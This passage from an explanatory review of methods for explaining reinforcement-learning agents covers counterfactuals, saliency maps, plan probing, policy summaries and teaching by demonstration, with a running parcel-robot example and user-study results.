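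Such a simulation gives a typical outcome, but users may want to know what would have happened on that particular trip. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot picking up an object. If someone asks what a different grasp would have done, the simulated object must have the same mass and friction as the real one. Comparing two plausible simulations can be misleading if these hidden details differ.

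*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened isn't enough to answer such questions, however much data it has. It also offers a correction for cases where the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. The correction takes the real outcome, adds the model's prediction for the alternative action, and subtracts its prediction for the action taken. Suppose the parcel robot drives straight ahead and a draught pushes it 5 cm to the left. The model predicts that driving straight keeps it on its line and that steering right moves it 20 cm to the right. Steering right would have put it about $20 - 5 = 15$ cm to the right.

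In four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation that the models explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, without retraining. The correction can fail when outcomes change abruptly, for instance if the draught would have pushed the robot over the edge of the stairs.

Which simulation to use depends on the question. The robot didn't know about the draught when it chose, so an ordinary prediction is the better basis for explaining why it went straight. To judge whether going straight was a mistake or bad luck, people need the corrected simulation.

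### A state in which the agent would have acted differently

Knowing what the other action would lead to doesn't tell a user how to get the agent to take it. For that, software can look for the smallest change to the state that changes the action:

$$\min_{s'} \; d(s, s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

Here $a'$ is the action the user expected and $d$ measures how different two states are. In the parcel robot's first task, the muddy route is worth 3. If the dry route had seven steps, the two routes would tie. If it had eight, it would be worth only 2, and the robot would take the muddy route. We could therefore tell a user that the robot would have driven through the mud if the dry route had been two steps longer.

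The answer depends on $d$. Removing the mud would also send the robot down the shorter route, and $d$ determines whether that is a smaller change than lengthening the other route. Some small changes are also difficult or impossible to make. Moving the robot one tile sideways barely changes its coordinates but might put it on the other side of a wall, a long drive away. With camera images, the search might produce a picture with half a mud tile that could not come from a real floor. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe how Olson and colleagues, and later Huber and colleagues, used image-generating networks to make altered states. Even if the picture is realistic, the game may not be able to reach that state.

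So the search should cover only states that someone could bring about. The robot can't dry the floor, but a cleaner can, and a user can move a crate. If the only suitable state is one that nobody can create, the answer may help a developer understand the policy but is no use to an operator.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, aim to generate states that resemble the agent's experience. They train a forward world model, and then a reverse one on the same data in reverse order, which predicts the previous state from an action and its result. When the user names the action they wanted, the forward model predicts its result, and the reverse model generates a picture of the state that would have come before it. Because the reverse model learned from states the agent had visited, its pictures are more likely to show possible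 states. But it did not learn which states make the policy choose an action, so it would be sensible to run the policy on the generated state to check that it chooses the action the user wanted.

The researchers tested the pictures on 70 people. They changed something in an agent's surroundings, and the agent then tried to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a modified version of Crafter. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw what the agent had expected at each snapshot. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

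| What the researchers did | Right with pictures | Right without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The pictures took no extra time, and people who saw them reported less mental effort and more trust. The result was weakest when an unneeded object was removed. Most people missed the removal even with the pictures, because it should make no difference to a good agent and so they had little reason to suspect it.

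Singh and colleagues deliberately trained agents that could cope with only one fixed layout. The picture of what the agent expected was therefore close to a picture of the original room, and participants could look for the difference. An agent trained in many rooms wouldn't have one expected layout, and the pictures might be much harder to use. The participants also only identified the problem, and did not try to fix it and see whether the agent then made coffee.

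### Which inputs mattered

A saliency map is a heatmap over the agent's input, usually a game screen, that highlights the areas that most affect the network's output. Some methods blur a small area or mask an object and measure how much the action scores or Q-values change. Others use the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

People can, to some extent, connect these maps to what happens in a game. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants matched maps to clips of Pac-Man and predicted the next move. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

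Inferring an agent's reason for an action from a bright area on a saliency map is much harder. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

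Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game itself, since blurring pixels can create screens that could never occur:

- **Aiming at tunnels.** In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball score many points from behind. The map lit up at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent was aiming for it. When the researchers moved the whole brick pattern sideways, the tunnel was still there but its brightness changed with its position.
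- **Using the score.** In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. The researchers froze the number, reset it, made it random or made it count down. The agent did worse to different degrees, but the maps hardly changed.
- **Watching nearby enemies.** Enemies in Amidar seemed to light up when they came close. Measurements over 1,000 frames found no consistent link between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies made almost no difference either.

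Saliency maps were partly right about the Amidar score. The number on the screen did affect how the agent played, which few people would have guessed, but the map couldn't show how the agent used it. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to come up with explanations, which researchers should then test. Their tests covered two games and agents trained by one method, so saliency maps might work better for other agents, but anyone who infers a reason from a map still needs to provide evidence for it.

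The same caution applies to newer maps, which can seem as plausible as the tunnel explanation did. Towers and colleagues made a separate map for each future reward in Breakout. The ball was bright in the map for the next reward, and the bricks were brighter in the map for a reward 40 steps away.

### Reward bars and saliency maps compared

Anderson and colleagues tested both on 124 people with no background in AI. Participants followed the strategy-game agent through 14 decisions. Each time, they predicted which of four areas it would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and one saw only the agent's action and the score. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions.

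Only the group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. The bars seemed to contribute more than the maps, since people who saw bars, taken together, did significantly better than people who didn't (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Eight people noticed the agent's exaggerated expectation of harming its friends, and all of them had seen the bars. People who had seen maps were more likely to notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die.

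The predictions were less encouraging, since no group improved over the 14 decisions and no explanation was best throughout. On four decisions, at least 75% of the people without any explanation predicted correctly. On some others, every group did no better than chance. When the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere and left a threatened friend alone, 77% of participants had predicted the wrong action.

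On three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some of those with both tried to take everything into account, when picking the enemy with the lowest health would have worked. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. An explanation can therefore help people describe an agent but still leave them unable to predict its next action, particularly in situations they have not yet seen explained. Participants in this study had to make predictions about such situations, unlike those in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study.

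### Reading the agent's plan

If a network plans ahead, its plan may explain an action better than anything computed from its inputs or values. The Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* stores 32 numbers for each square in each of its layers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Drawing the predictions as arrows gives a map of the route the agent plans for each box. For example, the map can show that the agent walked away from a box to push it from the other side.

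A probe might pick up information that the agent never uses, so they also tried changing the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the stored numbers so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. In levels that tested whether the agent would push a box the long way, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

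Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read a similar Sokoban network's plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, and many of them stand for one direction each. A high number on a square of a "right" grid means that a box there will go right. Clearing the values stored in the 59 grids that hold the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Editing the grids for box movements made the agent switch to an action the researchers had chosen 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for editing with probes. The researchers found the same structure in four other networks, but 21 of the 96 grids remain unexplained.

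Taufeeque and colleagues also partly worked out how the network forms its plan. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and strong routes suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. This begins to explain why the agent chose one plan over another, which the arrows alone can't do.

Sokoban suits this approach because its rules are simple and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes some evidence from chess, where Jenner and colleagues found that a strong network represents good moves several turns ahead and relies on these representations in certain positions.

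Results so far are worse for language models that act as agents. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could predict fairly well how committed a model was to its next action, with a correlation of 0.77. But when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a particular action, it took that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a random push of the same size. They may have pushed in the wrong direction, or the probe may have found something that accompanies the decision without causing it. Until an intervention works, a plan read from such a model is only a guess about its reasons.

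## Choosing demonstrations that teach a policy

An explanation of one action covers only one moment. To understand a whole policy, people can watch the agent act. Watching everything takes a long time, so researchers look for a few demonstrations, usually short clips, from which a viewer can infer the rest of the policy.

Random clips are a poor choice. The parcel robot spends most of a trip driving straight along corridors, and it would do so whether the penalty for mud was 1 point or 10. Someone could watch dozens of these clips without learning how the robot treats mud. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with self-driving cars. An aggressive car and a cautious one change lanes the same way when the next lane is empty, but when another car is there, the aggressive car cuts in front and the cautious car brakes and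 merges behind.

### Moments when a mistake would be costly

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose clips by the importance of a state, which they define as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same as VIPER's weight for picking training examples. The top of the staircase therefore scores 9, and a corridor tile scores 2.

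The software runs the agent through 50 games and keeps five clips. Whenever it finds a state more important than the least important one in its collection, it replaces that one with the new state. Each clip lasts 40 steps, including ten after the important state, so viewers can see what led up to it and what followed. The most important states may all look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection and can replace only that one. For the parcel robot, this could prevent a summary with five clips of the same staircase.

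Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three Pac-Man players with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. They showed 40 people clips of two players at a time, asked which player they wanted to play on their behalf, and paid a bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest and strongest players, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early in the game.

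The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs in this experiment. In a second experiment with 48 people, it was significant for all three pairs, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV further improved choices between the two weakest players, which were the hardest to tell apart. But people's confidence didn't always match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

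Judging which agent is better is easier than predicting what an agent will do. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that early studies of such summaries mostly asked about skill and trust, and argues against choosing clips only by the largest gaps in value. For example, the parcel robot's best option at the fork is worth 4, and its worst, reversing, wastes two steps and is worth 2. The gap gives the fork an importance of 2, the same as any corridor tile, although the fork is the only place where the robot shows how much it avoids mud.

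Other measures rank states differently. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, so a terrible action that the agent would never consider no longer makes a state important. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, ranks states by how much switching to a baseline policy would change the later rewards. Suppose the baseline always takes the shortest safe route. The parcel robot loses 1 point by switching to it at the fork but nothing by switching just after, so this measure does pick out the fork.

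### Moments when two agents disagree

Separate summaries can make two good agents look the same, because both may act identically whenever a mistake would be costly. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, developed the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm to compare agents in the same situations:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the software checks which action the other agent would take.
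2. When the two actions differ, the software lets the other agent play on from that state for a few steps and records where it goes.
3. The software then returns to the disagreement, and the leader continues until the next one.
4. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.
5. The software ranks the disagreements and keeps the top five, leaving out clips that overlap too much.

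Two agents may have Q-values on different scales, so the software first rescales each agent's values to lie between 0 and 1:

$$Q'(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

The minimum and maximum are over all states and actions. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled Q-values there. The importance of a disagreement is then

$$\left| V(s_{\text{leader}}) - V(s_{\text{other}}) \right|$$

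where the two states are the ones the agents reach at the end of the recording. Amitai and Amir use these final states because some disagreements hardly matter. For example, one car might overtake on the left and another on the right, each with a low value for the other's choice, and both end up in the same place.

However, this measure leaves out rewards and penalties along the way. Suppose we compare the parcel robots from the first and second tasks three steps after the fork. The second robot has crossed the mud and is one step from the desk, while the first is still three steps away on the dry route. Before rescaling, each robot's value for the nearer position is 2 points higher than for the farther one, whether the penalty for crossing the mud was 3 points or 30.

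In a study with 74 people, Amitai and Amir used three agents that played Frogger reasonably well, with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. One HIGHLIGHTS clip showed the best agent hopping back and forth between logs, and viewers thought the agent was indecisive.

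The second study asked 45 people which of two simulated cars had more of a certain trait, such as a preference for keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS clips led to significantly better answers than HIGHLIGHTS clips for only one pair of cars. This was mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show one car only in the bottom lane, which made it look like the car that had earned rewards for driving there. DISAGREEMENTS clips could also mislead people. In some, one car had an empty lane and drove faster than the other, so it seemed to have a weaker preference for keeping its distance. Neither study found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction.

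Two agents may disagree because they differ in skill or in priorities. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attribute a disagreement to priorities if three conditions hold: both agents strongly favour their own action, they value the current state about equally, and each values the state it reaches a few steps later about as highly as the other values its own. If one agent values its later state much less, it is probably less skilled. The software then describes the conditions each agent tends to reach, such as a higher speed.

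Disagreements can also be presented as rules. Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, collect the states where two policies diverge and train a readable classifier to describe them. For the two parcel robots, a rule could be that they take different routes around a single mud tile only when the detour adds two steps. The two policies can also belong to the same agent before and after an update, as in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025).

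### Demonstrations that rule out wrong beliefs

Someone who knows how the parcel robot weighs mud against steps can predict its route on a new floor plan. Machine teaching is a way of choosing examples that could let a learner work out these weights. It requires a model of how the learner reasons. For demonstrations, the usual model is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring rewards from behaviour.

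Let $\psi_{\text{taken}}$ be the feature counts of the route the robot took, and $\psi_{\text{other}}$ those of another route it could have taken. If the robot acts optimally, its route is worth at least as much as the other one, so $\mathbf{w} \cdot \psi_{\text{taken}} \ge \mathbf{w} \cdot \psi_{\text{other}}$, or

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (\psi_{\text{taken}} - \psi_{\text{other}}) \ge 0$$

This is called a half-space constraint, because the weights that satisfy it lie on one side of a plane through the origin.

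In one demonstration, the parcel robot takes the dry route. In another, elsewhere in the building, it drives through a mud tile that would take four extra steps to avoid. The table lists deliveries, steps and mud crossings, in that order.

| Demonstration | Route taken | Other route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a two-step detour | (1, 6, 0) | (1, 4, 1) | (0, 2, −1) |
| Refuses a four-step detour | (1, 4, 1) | (1, 8, 0) | (0, −4, 1) |

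The detour gives $2w_{\text{steps}} - w_{\text{mud}} \ge 0$, so $w_{\text{mud}} \le 2w_{\text{steps}}$. Because both weights are negative, the penalty for a mud tile is at least the penalty for two steps. The refusal gives $-4w_{\text{steps}} + w_{\text{mud}} \ge 0$, so $w_{\text{mud}} \ge 4w_{\text{steps}}$, and the penalty for a mud tile is at most the penalty for four steps; the true value is three steps.

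The viewer doesn't need to know the exact penalty for mud to predict what the robot will do at a single mud tile. On a grid, a detour always adds an even number of steps, so any penalty between two and four steps leads to the same choices. For a row of three mud tiles, she needs a more precise estimate. If the detour adds eight steps, the robot takes it, because the total penalty for the mud would be 9. A viewer who thinks each tile's penalty is 2.5 would expect the robot to drive through, for a total of 7.5, so she needs another demonstration.

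No number of demonstrations can show that the penalty for a step is exactly 1 point, because the robot would take all the same routes if a designer doubled every weight.

### What the viewer expected to see

Each constraint depends on the alternative route the viewer has in mind. Standard inverse reinforcement learning generates alternative routes by changing one action and then letting the robot continue as usual. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue that people rarely think of such routes. After seeing the robot avoid mud once, a viewer may expect it to avoid mud everywhere, even when that takes four extra steps, but is unlikely to imagine it going around the mud on the way out and through it on the way back.

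Their software therefore samples weights the viewer might think are correct and calculates the best route for each. It then picks the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of the weights still possible. In their user study, modelling the viewer this way made people's predictions worse on easy tests but better on hard ones.

People also can't tell a perfect route from one that is almost as good. Huang and colleagues used several models of a viewer who reasons approximately to choose demonstrations of a self-driving car. One model led to significantly better predictions than a model of exact reasoning, and the others did about as well as the exact model. Predictions also tended to be better when the examples covered every strategy the car could use, including both cutting in front of other cars and braking to merge behind them. Combining an approximate model with this coverage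 worked best.

### Checking what the learner believes

A fixed set of demonstrations can't adapt to someone who misunderstands the first one. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, add tests and feedback:

1. The software shows demonstrations for one lesson, such as the limits on the cost of mud, with one new constraint at a time.
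2. The learner predicts the robot's route in a new environment.
3. If she is wrong, she sees her route next to the correct one, then a simple demonstration of what she missed, then another test.
4. If she is wrong again, she gets more tests with feedback until she is right.
5. The next lesson begins.

The software chooses demonstrations and tests using a particle filter, a large collection of guesses about what the learner believes. Each guess, or particle, is a set of reward weights with a probability. After a demonstration, the particles that satisfy its constraints keep their relative probabilities. The others become less likely, and those furthest from satisfying the constraints lose the most probability. The software doesn't delete them, since the learner may not have understood the demonstration.

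Suppose there are three particles, with costs of 1, 3 and 5 for mud, and all are equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that breaking a constraint always divides a particle's probability by five. Here is how the probabilities change when the learner sees the robot take the two-step detour and then wrongly predicts that it will take a four-step one:

| Believed cost of mud | At the start | After the demonstration | After the wrong answer |
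|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 9% | 3% |
| 3 | 33% | 45% | 16% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% | 81% |

Her wrong answer suggests that she overestimates the penalty for driving through mud, so the software would show her the robot driving through mud to avoid a long detour. The software occasionally replaces unlikely particles with new ones near the likely ones, and it resets the filter if her answers conflict too strongly with all of them.

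Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and analysed the results of 204, in three equal groups. One group saw only demonstrations, another also got tests with feedback, and the third went through the full loop. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. People learned a delivery task and a harder task in which the robot could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. The researchers measured how much reward people's predicted routes lost compared with the robot's best route. The average loss was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full loop. Only the 43% difference between demonstrations alone and the full loop was significant, and it came mostly from the skateboard task.

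People who went through the full loop didn't rate their understanding any higher. On the skateboard task, people who got tests without extra demonstrations found the teaching less usable than people who got no tests, and some of them wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

### Learning from wrong routes

School pupils sometimes remember a method better after correcting someone else's mistake. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested whether this works for robot policies, using the same two tasks. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and got feedback on the same test environments, but the tests took different forms:

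- The control group (14 people) predicted the robot's route.
- The self-explanation group (13) predicted the route and wrote down their reasoning.
- The erroneous-example group (12) saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one.

The wrong routes came from common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data, such as driving through mud when a short detour was better.

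On a test right after the lessons, the groups did not differ significantly in correct routes or lost reward. Thirty people took another test 24 to 36 hours later, and again the groups did not differ significantly. Between the two tests, the average number of correct routes rose in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group. Narayan takes this as a sign that the exercises improve retention, but these changes were not significant either (p = 0.59), and only eight people from the self-explanation group came back. Narayan estimates that a study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

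Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mostly by weighing costs and rewards, for example by asking whether a recharging station was worth the extra distance. Only two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. The others mainly restated the goal, commented on how confident they felt, or gave explanations that fitted no category. People who weighed costs and rewards generally predicted best on both tests, though one person whose explanation fitted no category did as well or better on some measures.

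### Do people really infer rewards?

Narayan sees these explanations as support for modelling viewers with inverse reinforcement learning. But an earlier and larger study suggests that how well this model fits viewers depends on the task. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared it with imitation, in which a viewer finds the most similar example and expects the same action, without thinking about goals. They made one summary for each model and had 147 people predict an agent's actions from one of them.

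In one task, the agent chose drugs for simulated HIV patients based on six measurements, with the names of the disease, drugs and measurements disguised. 78% of participants described some form of imitation, and only one described inferring rewards. Participants got 45% of the actions right with the summary designed for imitation and 33% with the other summary, compared with 25% for random guessing.

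In the other task, a grid of coloured tiles with different rewards, 27% of people described inferring rewards and 15% described imitation. The remaining answers were too vague to classify. Accuracy was about the same with both summaries, at 38% and 37%, but people who inferred rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for people who imitated.

The difference between the tasks makes sense because inferring rewards helps only if people can then work out how to earn them. Most people can plan a route across a grid, but they can't easily predict how an unfamiliar drug will change six measurements. Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the subject may matter too.

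Both studies found that people who reasoned about rewards usually predicted better on grids. But neither study assigned people a way of reasoning, so people who are good at such puzzles may also tend to think about rewards. Software that used the reasoning a summary was designed for did much better than people, predicting 67% to 100% of the test actions correctly. One reason is that people used the wrong features. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colours mattered. Lee and colleagues told their participants which features earned rewards, but people who encounter a robot in everyday life don't have that information.

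### What a selected set of clips can hide

Summaries of important moments don't show how common those moments are. Viewers who see five clips of the parcel robot beside a staircase might think it spends most of its time there. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, because their participants sometimes based a choice on a single event.

A more serious problem is that HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values. Suppose the parcel robot never learned that falling down the stairs is dangerous. Its Q-values at the top of the staircase would be close together, and HIGHLIGHTS would leave out the clip the robot's owner most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poorly trained agents may not identify the right states, and suggest combining Q-values from several agents.

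Machine teaching can miss faults for a different reason, because it chooses clips only to teach the reward weights. If the robot avoids one corridor because of a fault in training, clips that teach the penalty for mud may not show that corridor. A learner could pass every test about mud and still be surprised by the robot's route.

Viewers can look for some of these gaps themselves if they can ask for particular situations, such as the robot at the top of the stairs. Lee and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Qian and Unhelkar let people request demonstrations. People performed best and gave the highest ratings when the software chose some of the clips and they chose the others.

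## Explaining how an agent adapted to a new task

Someone who has watched the parcel robot throughout its first task can predict its routes well. Then the penalty for mud drops to 1, and the robot drives through a mud tile it always used to avoid. She doesn't need to learn the whole policy again, only what has changed and why. A full explanation of the adaptation answers four questions:

- What is different about the task?
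- What did the agent take the new task to be?
- What did it keep from before?
- What does it now do differently?

If the robot calculates its values from stored feature counts, all four answers are short:

| Question | Answer for the parcel robot |
|---|---|
| What is different | The penalty for crossing a mud tile has dropped from 3 to 1. The other rewards and the building are the same. |
| What the robot took the task to be | Deliveries earn 10, steps cost 1 and mud costs 1, which is correct. |
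| What it kept | The feature counts of both routes: four steps and one mud crossing, or six steps and no mud, with one delivery each. |
| What it does differently | It takes the muddy route at the fork. |

One answer can be right while another is wrong, which helps to locate a fault. A robot that puts the new penalty at 2.5 will stay on the dry route, so its behaviour won't change even though the task has. A robot that has the correct new penalty but feature counts from before someone built a wall will set off along a route that the wall now blocks. If the weights and counts are correct and the robot still turns the wrong way, the fault must be in how it chooses actions.

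### The penalty at which the route changes

An explanation should also connect the change in the task to the change in behaviour. With a penalty of $m$ for a mud tile, the muddy route is worth $6 - m$ and the dry route is worth 4, so the robot switches at $m = 2$. Both routes earn the same delivery reward, so the choice depends only on whether the mud penalty is larger than the penalty for two extra steps. A drop in the mud penalty from 3 to 2.5 would have changed the task but not the route. "The penalty fell below 2, the amount lost by taking the detour" is therefore a better explanation than "the penalty fell".

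The same reasoning works elsewhere in the building. If a detour adds $d$ steps and avoids $k$ mud tiles, the robot takes it when $d < km$. This means $d < 3k$ in the first task and $d < k$ in the second. So the robot changes its route wherever the detour adds more than one step but fewer than three per mud tile avoided. A user can apply this rule to a floor plan she has never seen.

A third route can spoil the account. Imagine that a door opens at the same time as the penalty drops, giving access to a four-step route over a carpet, and that crossing the carpet costs 1.5. This route is worth $10 - 4 - 1.5 = 4.5$ whatever mud costs. The robot's choices would be:

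| | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Mud costs 3 | dry (4) | carpet (4.5) |
| Mud costs 1 | muddy (5) | muddy (5) |

When the mud penalty is 1, the robot takes the muddy route whether the door is open or closed, so someone watching it would see nothing wrong with the old explanation. But with the door open, the robot would have left the dry route even if the penalty were still 3, and it would take the muddy route only if the penalty fell below 1.5. At 1.8, it would go over the carpet.

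A third route doesn't change the explanation if it is never the best one at any penalty $m$ between 3 and 1. Because each route's value changes linearly with $m$, we only need to check the third route at 3, at 1, and at the penalty where the first two routes tie. In a building with hundreds of routes, software could lower the penalty gradually and report each change in the best route.

### What the agent took the task to be

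So far, someone has given the robot its new weights, but often an agent has to work out the task from experience. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines task inference as inferring how probable each possible task is, given what the agent has seen.

What an agent observes depends on where it goes. The dry route never touches mud, so a robot that sticks to its old policy will never find out that the mud penalty has dropped. Suppose it has ten trips to make and assigns probability $p$ to the penalty still being 3, and $1-p$ to its being 1. Trying the muddy route loses the robot 1 point once if the penalty is still 3, and gains it 1 point on each of the ten trips if the penalty has dropped. Trying is worthwhile if $p < 10(1-p)$, or $p < 10/11$, so a robot that is 80% sure the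 penalty is still 3 should try the muddy route. "It has learned that the penalty dropped" would be a false explanation of that first crossing, because the robot crossed to find out whether it had. To explain actions during adaptation, we need to know what the agent believed at the time as well as what it concluded.

Whether anyone can read those beliefs depends on the form they take. A readable example is in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020), where a task is a graph of subtasks, such as picking up a mug or boiling an egg. The graph gives the reward for each subtask and the conditions the agent must meet before starting it. The agent builds the graph as follows:

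1. It explores for a few episodes. At every step, its input includes which subtasks it has completed and which are available.
2. For each subtask, software fits a small decision tree that predicts availability from the completed subtasks, and turns the tree into a logical condition.
3. The software estimates each subtask's reward as the average the agent received for it.
4. A second policy takes the finished graph as its input and acts on it.

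During exploration, the agent earns a bonus for reaching new combinations of completed subtasks, which provide new examples for the trees. The method inferred graphs accurately in two grid worlds and in StarCraft II, and adapted more efficiently than older methods. For the parcel robot, the graph would show that "deliver" is worth 10 and becomes available after "collect". A user could spot a missing condition, which would matter because the policy acts on the graph. The graph is readable largely because the designers named the subtasks in advance and supplied the signals for availability.

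Many newer methods store the inferred task as a vector instead. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) presents CRAFT, which infers the vector from states and rewards, without the agent's actions. CRAFT also doesn't use the policy's training signals to train the inference network. Both choices are meant to make the vector describe the task rather than the agent's current behavior. On a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, CRAFT adapted faster than comparable methods.

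This vector isn't readable because no single number in it has to represent the penalty for mud. However, methods of this kind can train the vector by using it to reconstruct rewards and changes of state, so an engineer may be able to feed in a step onto a mud tile and look at the predicted reward. A prediction of −2 would mean a penalty of 1 for the step and 1 for the mud. That would reveal one part of the inferred task, although the policy might still use the vector in some other way.

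An instruction in plain English looks like the ideal readable task. Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi (2026), in *From Trajectories to Instructions*, adapt a policy to a new task from an instruction alone. A language model turns the instruction into a vector, and another network turns this vector into an adjustment for every weight in the policy:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \delta f(\text{instruction})$$

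Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's shared weights, $f$ produces the adjustments and $\delta$ sets their size. The agent needs no practice in the new task. In seven grid-world environments, training took less time per iteration than with MAML, a standard method that adapts by collecting experience and adjusting the weights to it.

However, the instruction shows only what the user asked for, not how the agent interpreted it. If someone asks for a parcel to go to "the desk by the window" and the adjusted policy heads for the nearest desk, the instruction is still clear, but the misunderstanding is somewhere in a long list of numbers. Singla and colleagues describe this kind of adaptation as more interpretable, but only its input is more interpretable.

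People can also teach a task by demonstration, which leaves room for a different misunderstanding. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. Either the distance doesn't matter to them or they were too busy with the cup to control it. In the researchers' model, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

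$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i w_i \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight the person puts on feature $i$, $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the feature's total in the demonstration, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the person attended to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i w_i$. If the product is zero, nobody can tell from them whether the person didn't care or didn't pay attention.

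The software looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. A language model helps limit the search to features that are likely to matter. The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In a user study with a real robot arm, people who got such explanations gave more informative demonstrations than people who got no guidance or only watched the robot. This is good evidence that the explanations help people teach the robot. It doesn't show that people knew what weights the robot had inferred, because the explanations cover only the feature the robot is uncertain about.

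### What the agent kept

A robot with stored feature counts can list what it reused, but most networks can't. A common way to adapt a network is to copy its weights and continue training. *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* (Campbell, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that it then isn't clear what useful knowledge the old network contained or where it was stored.

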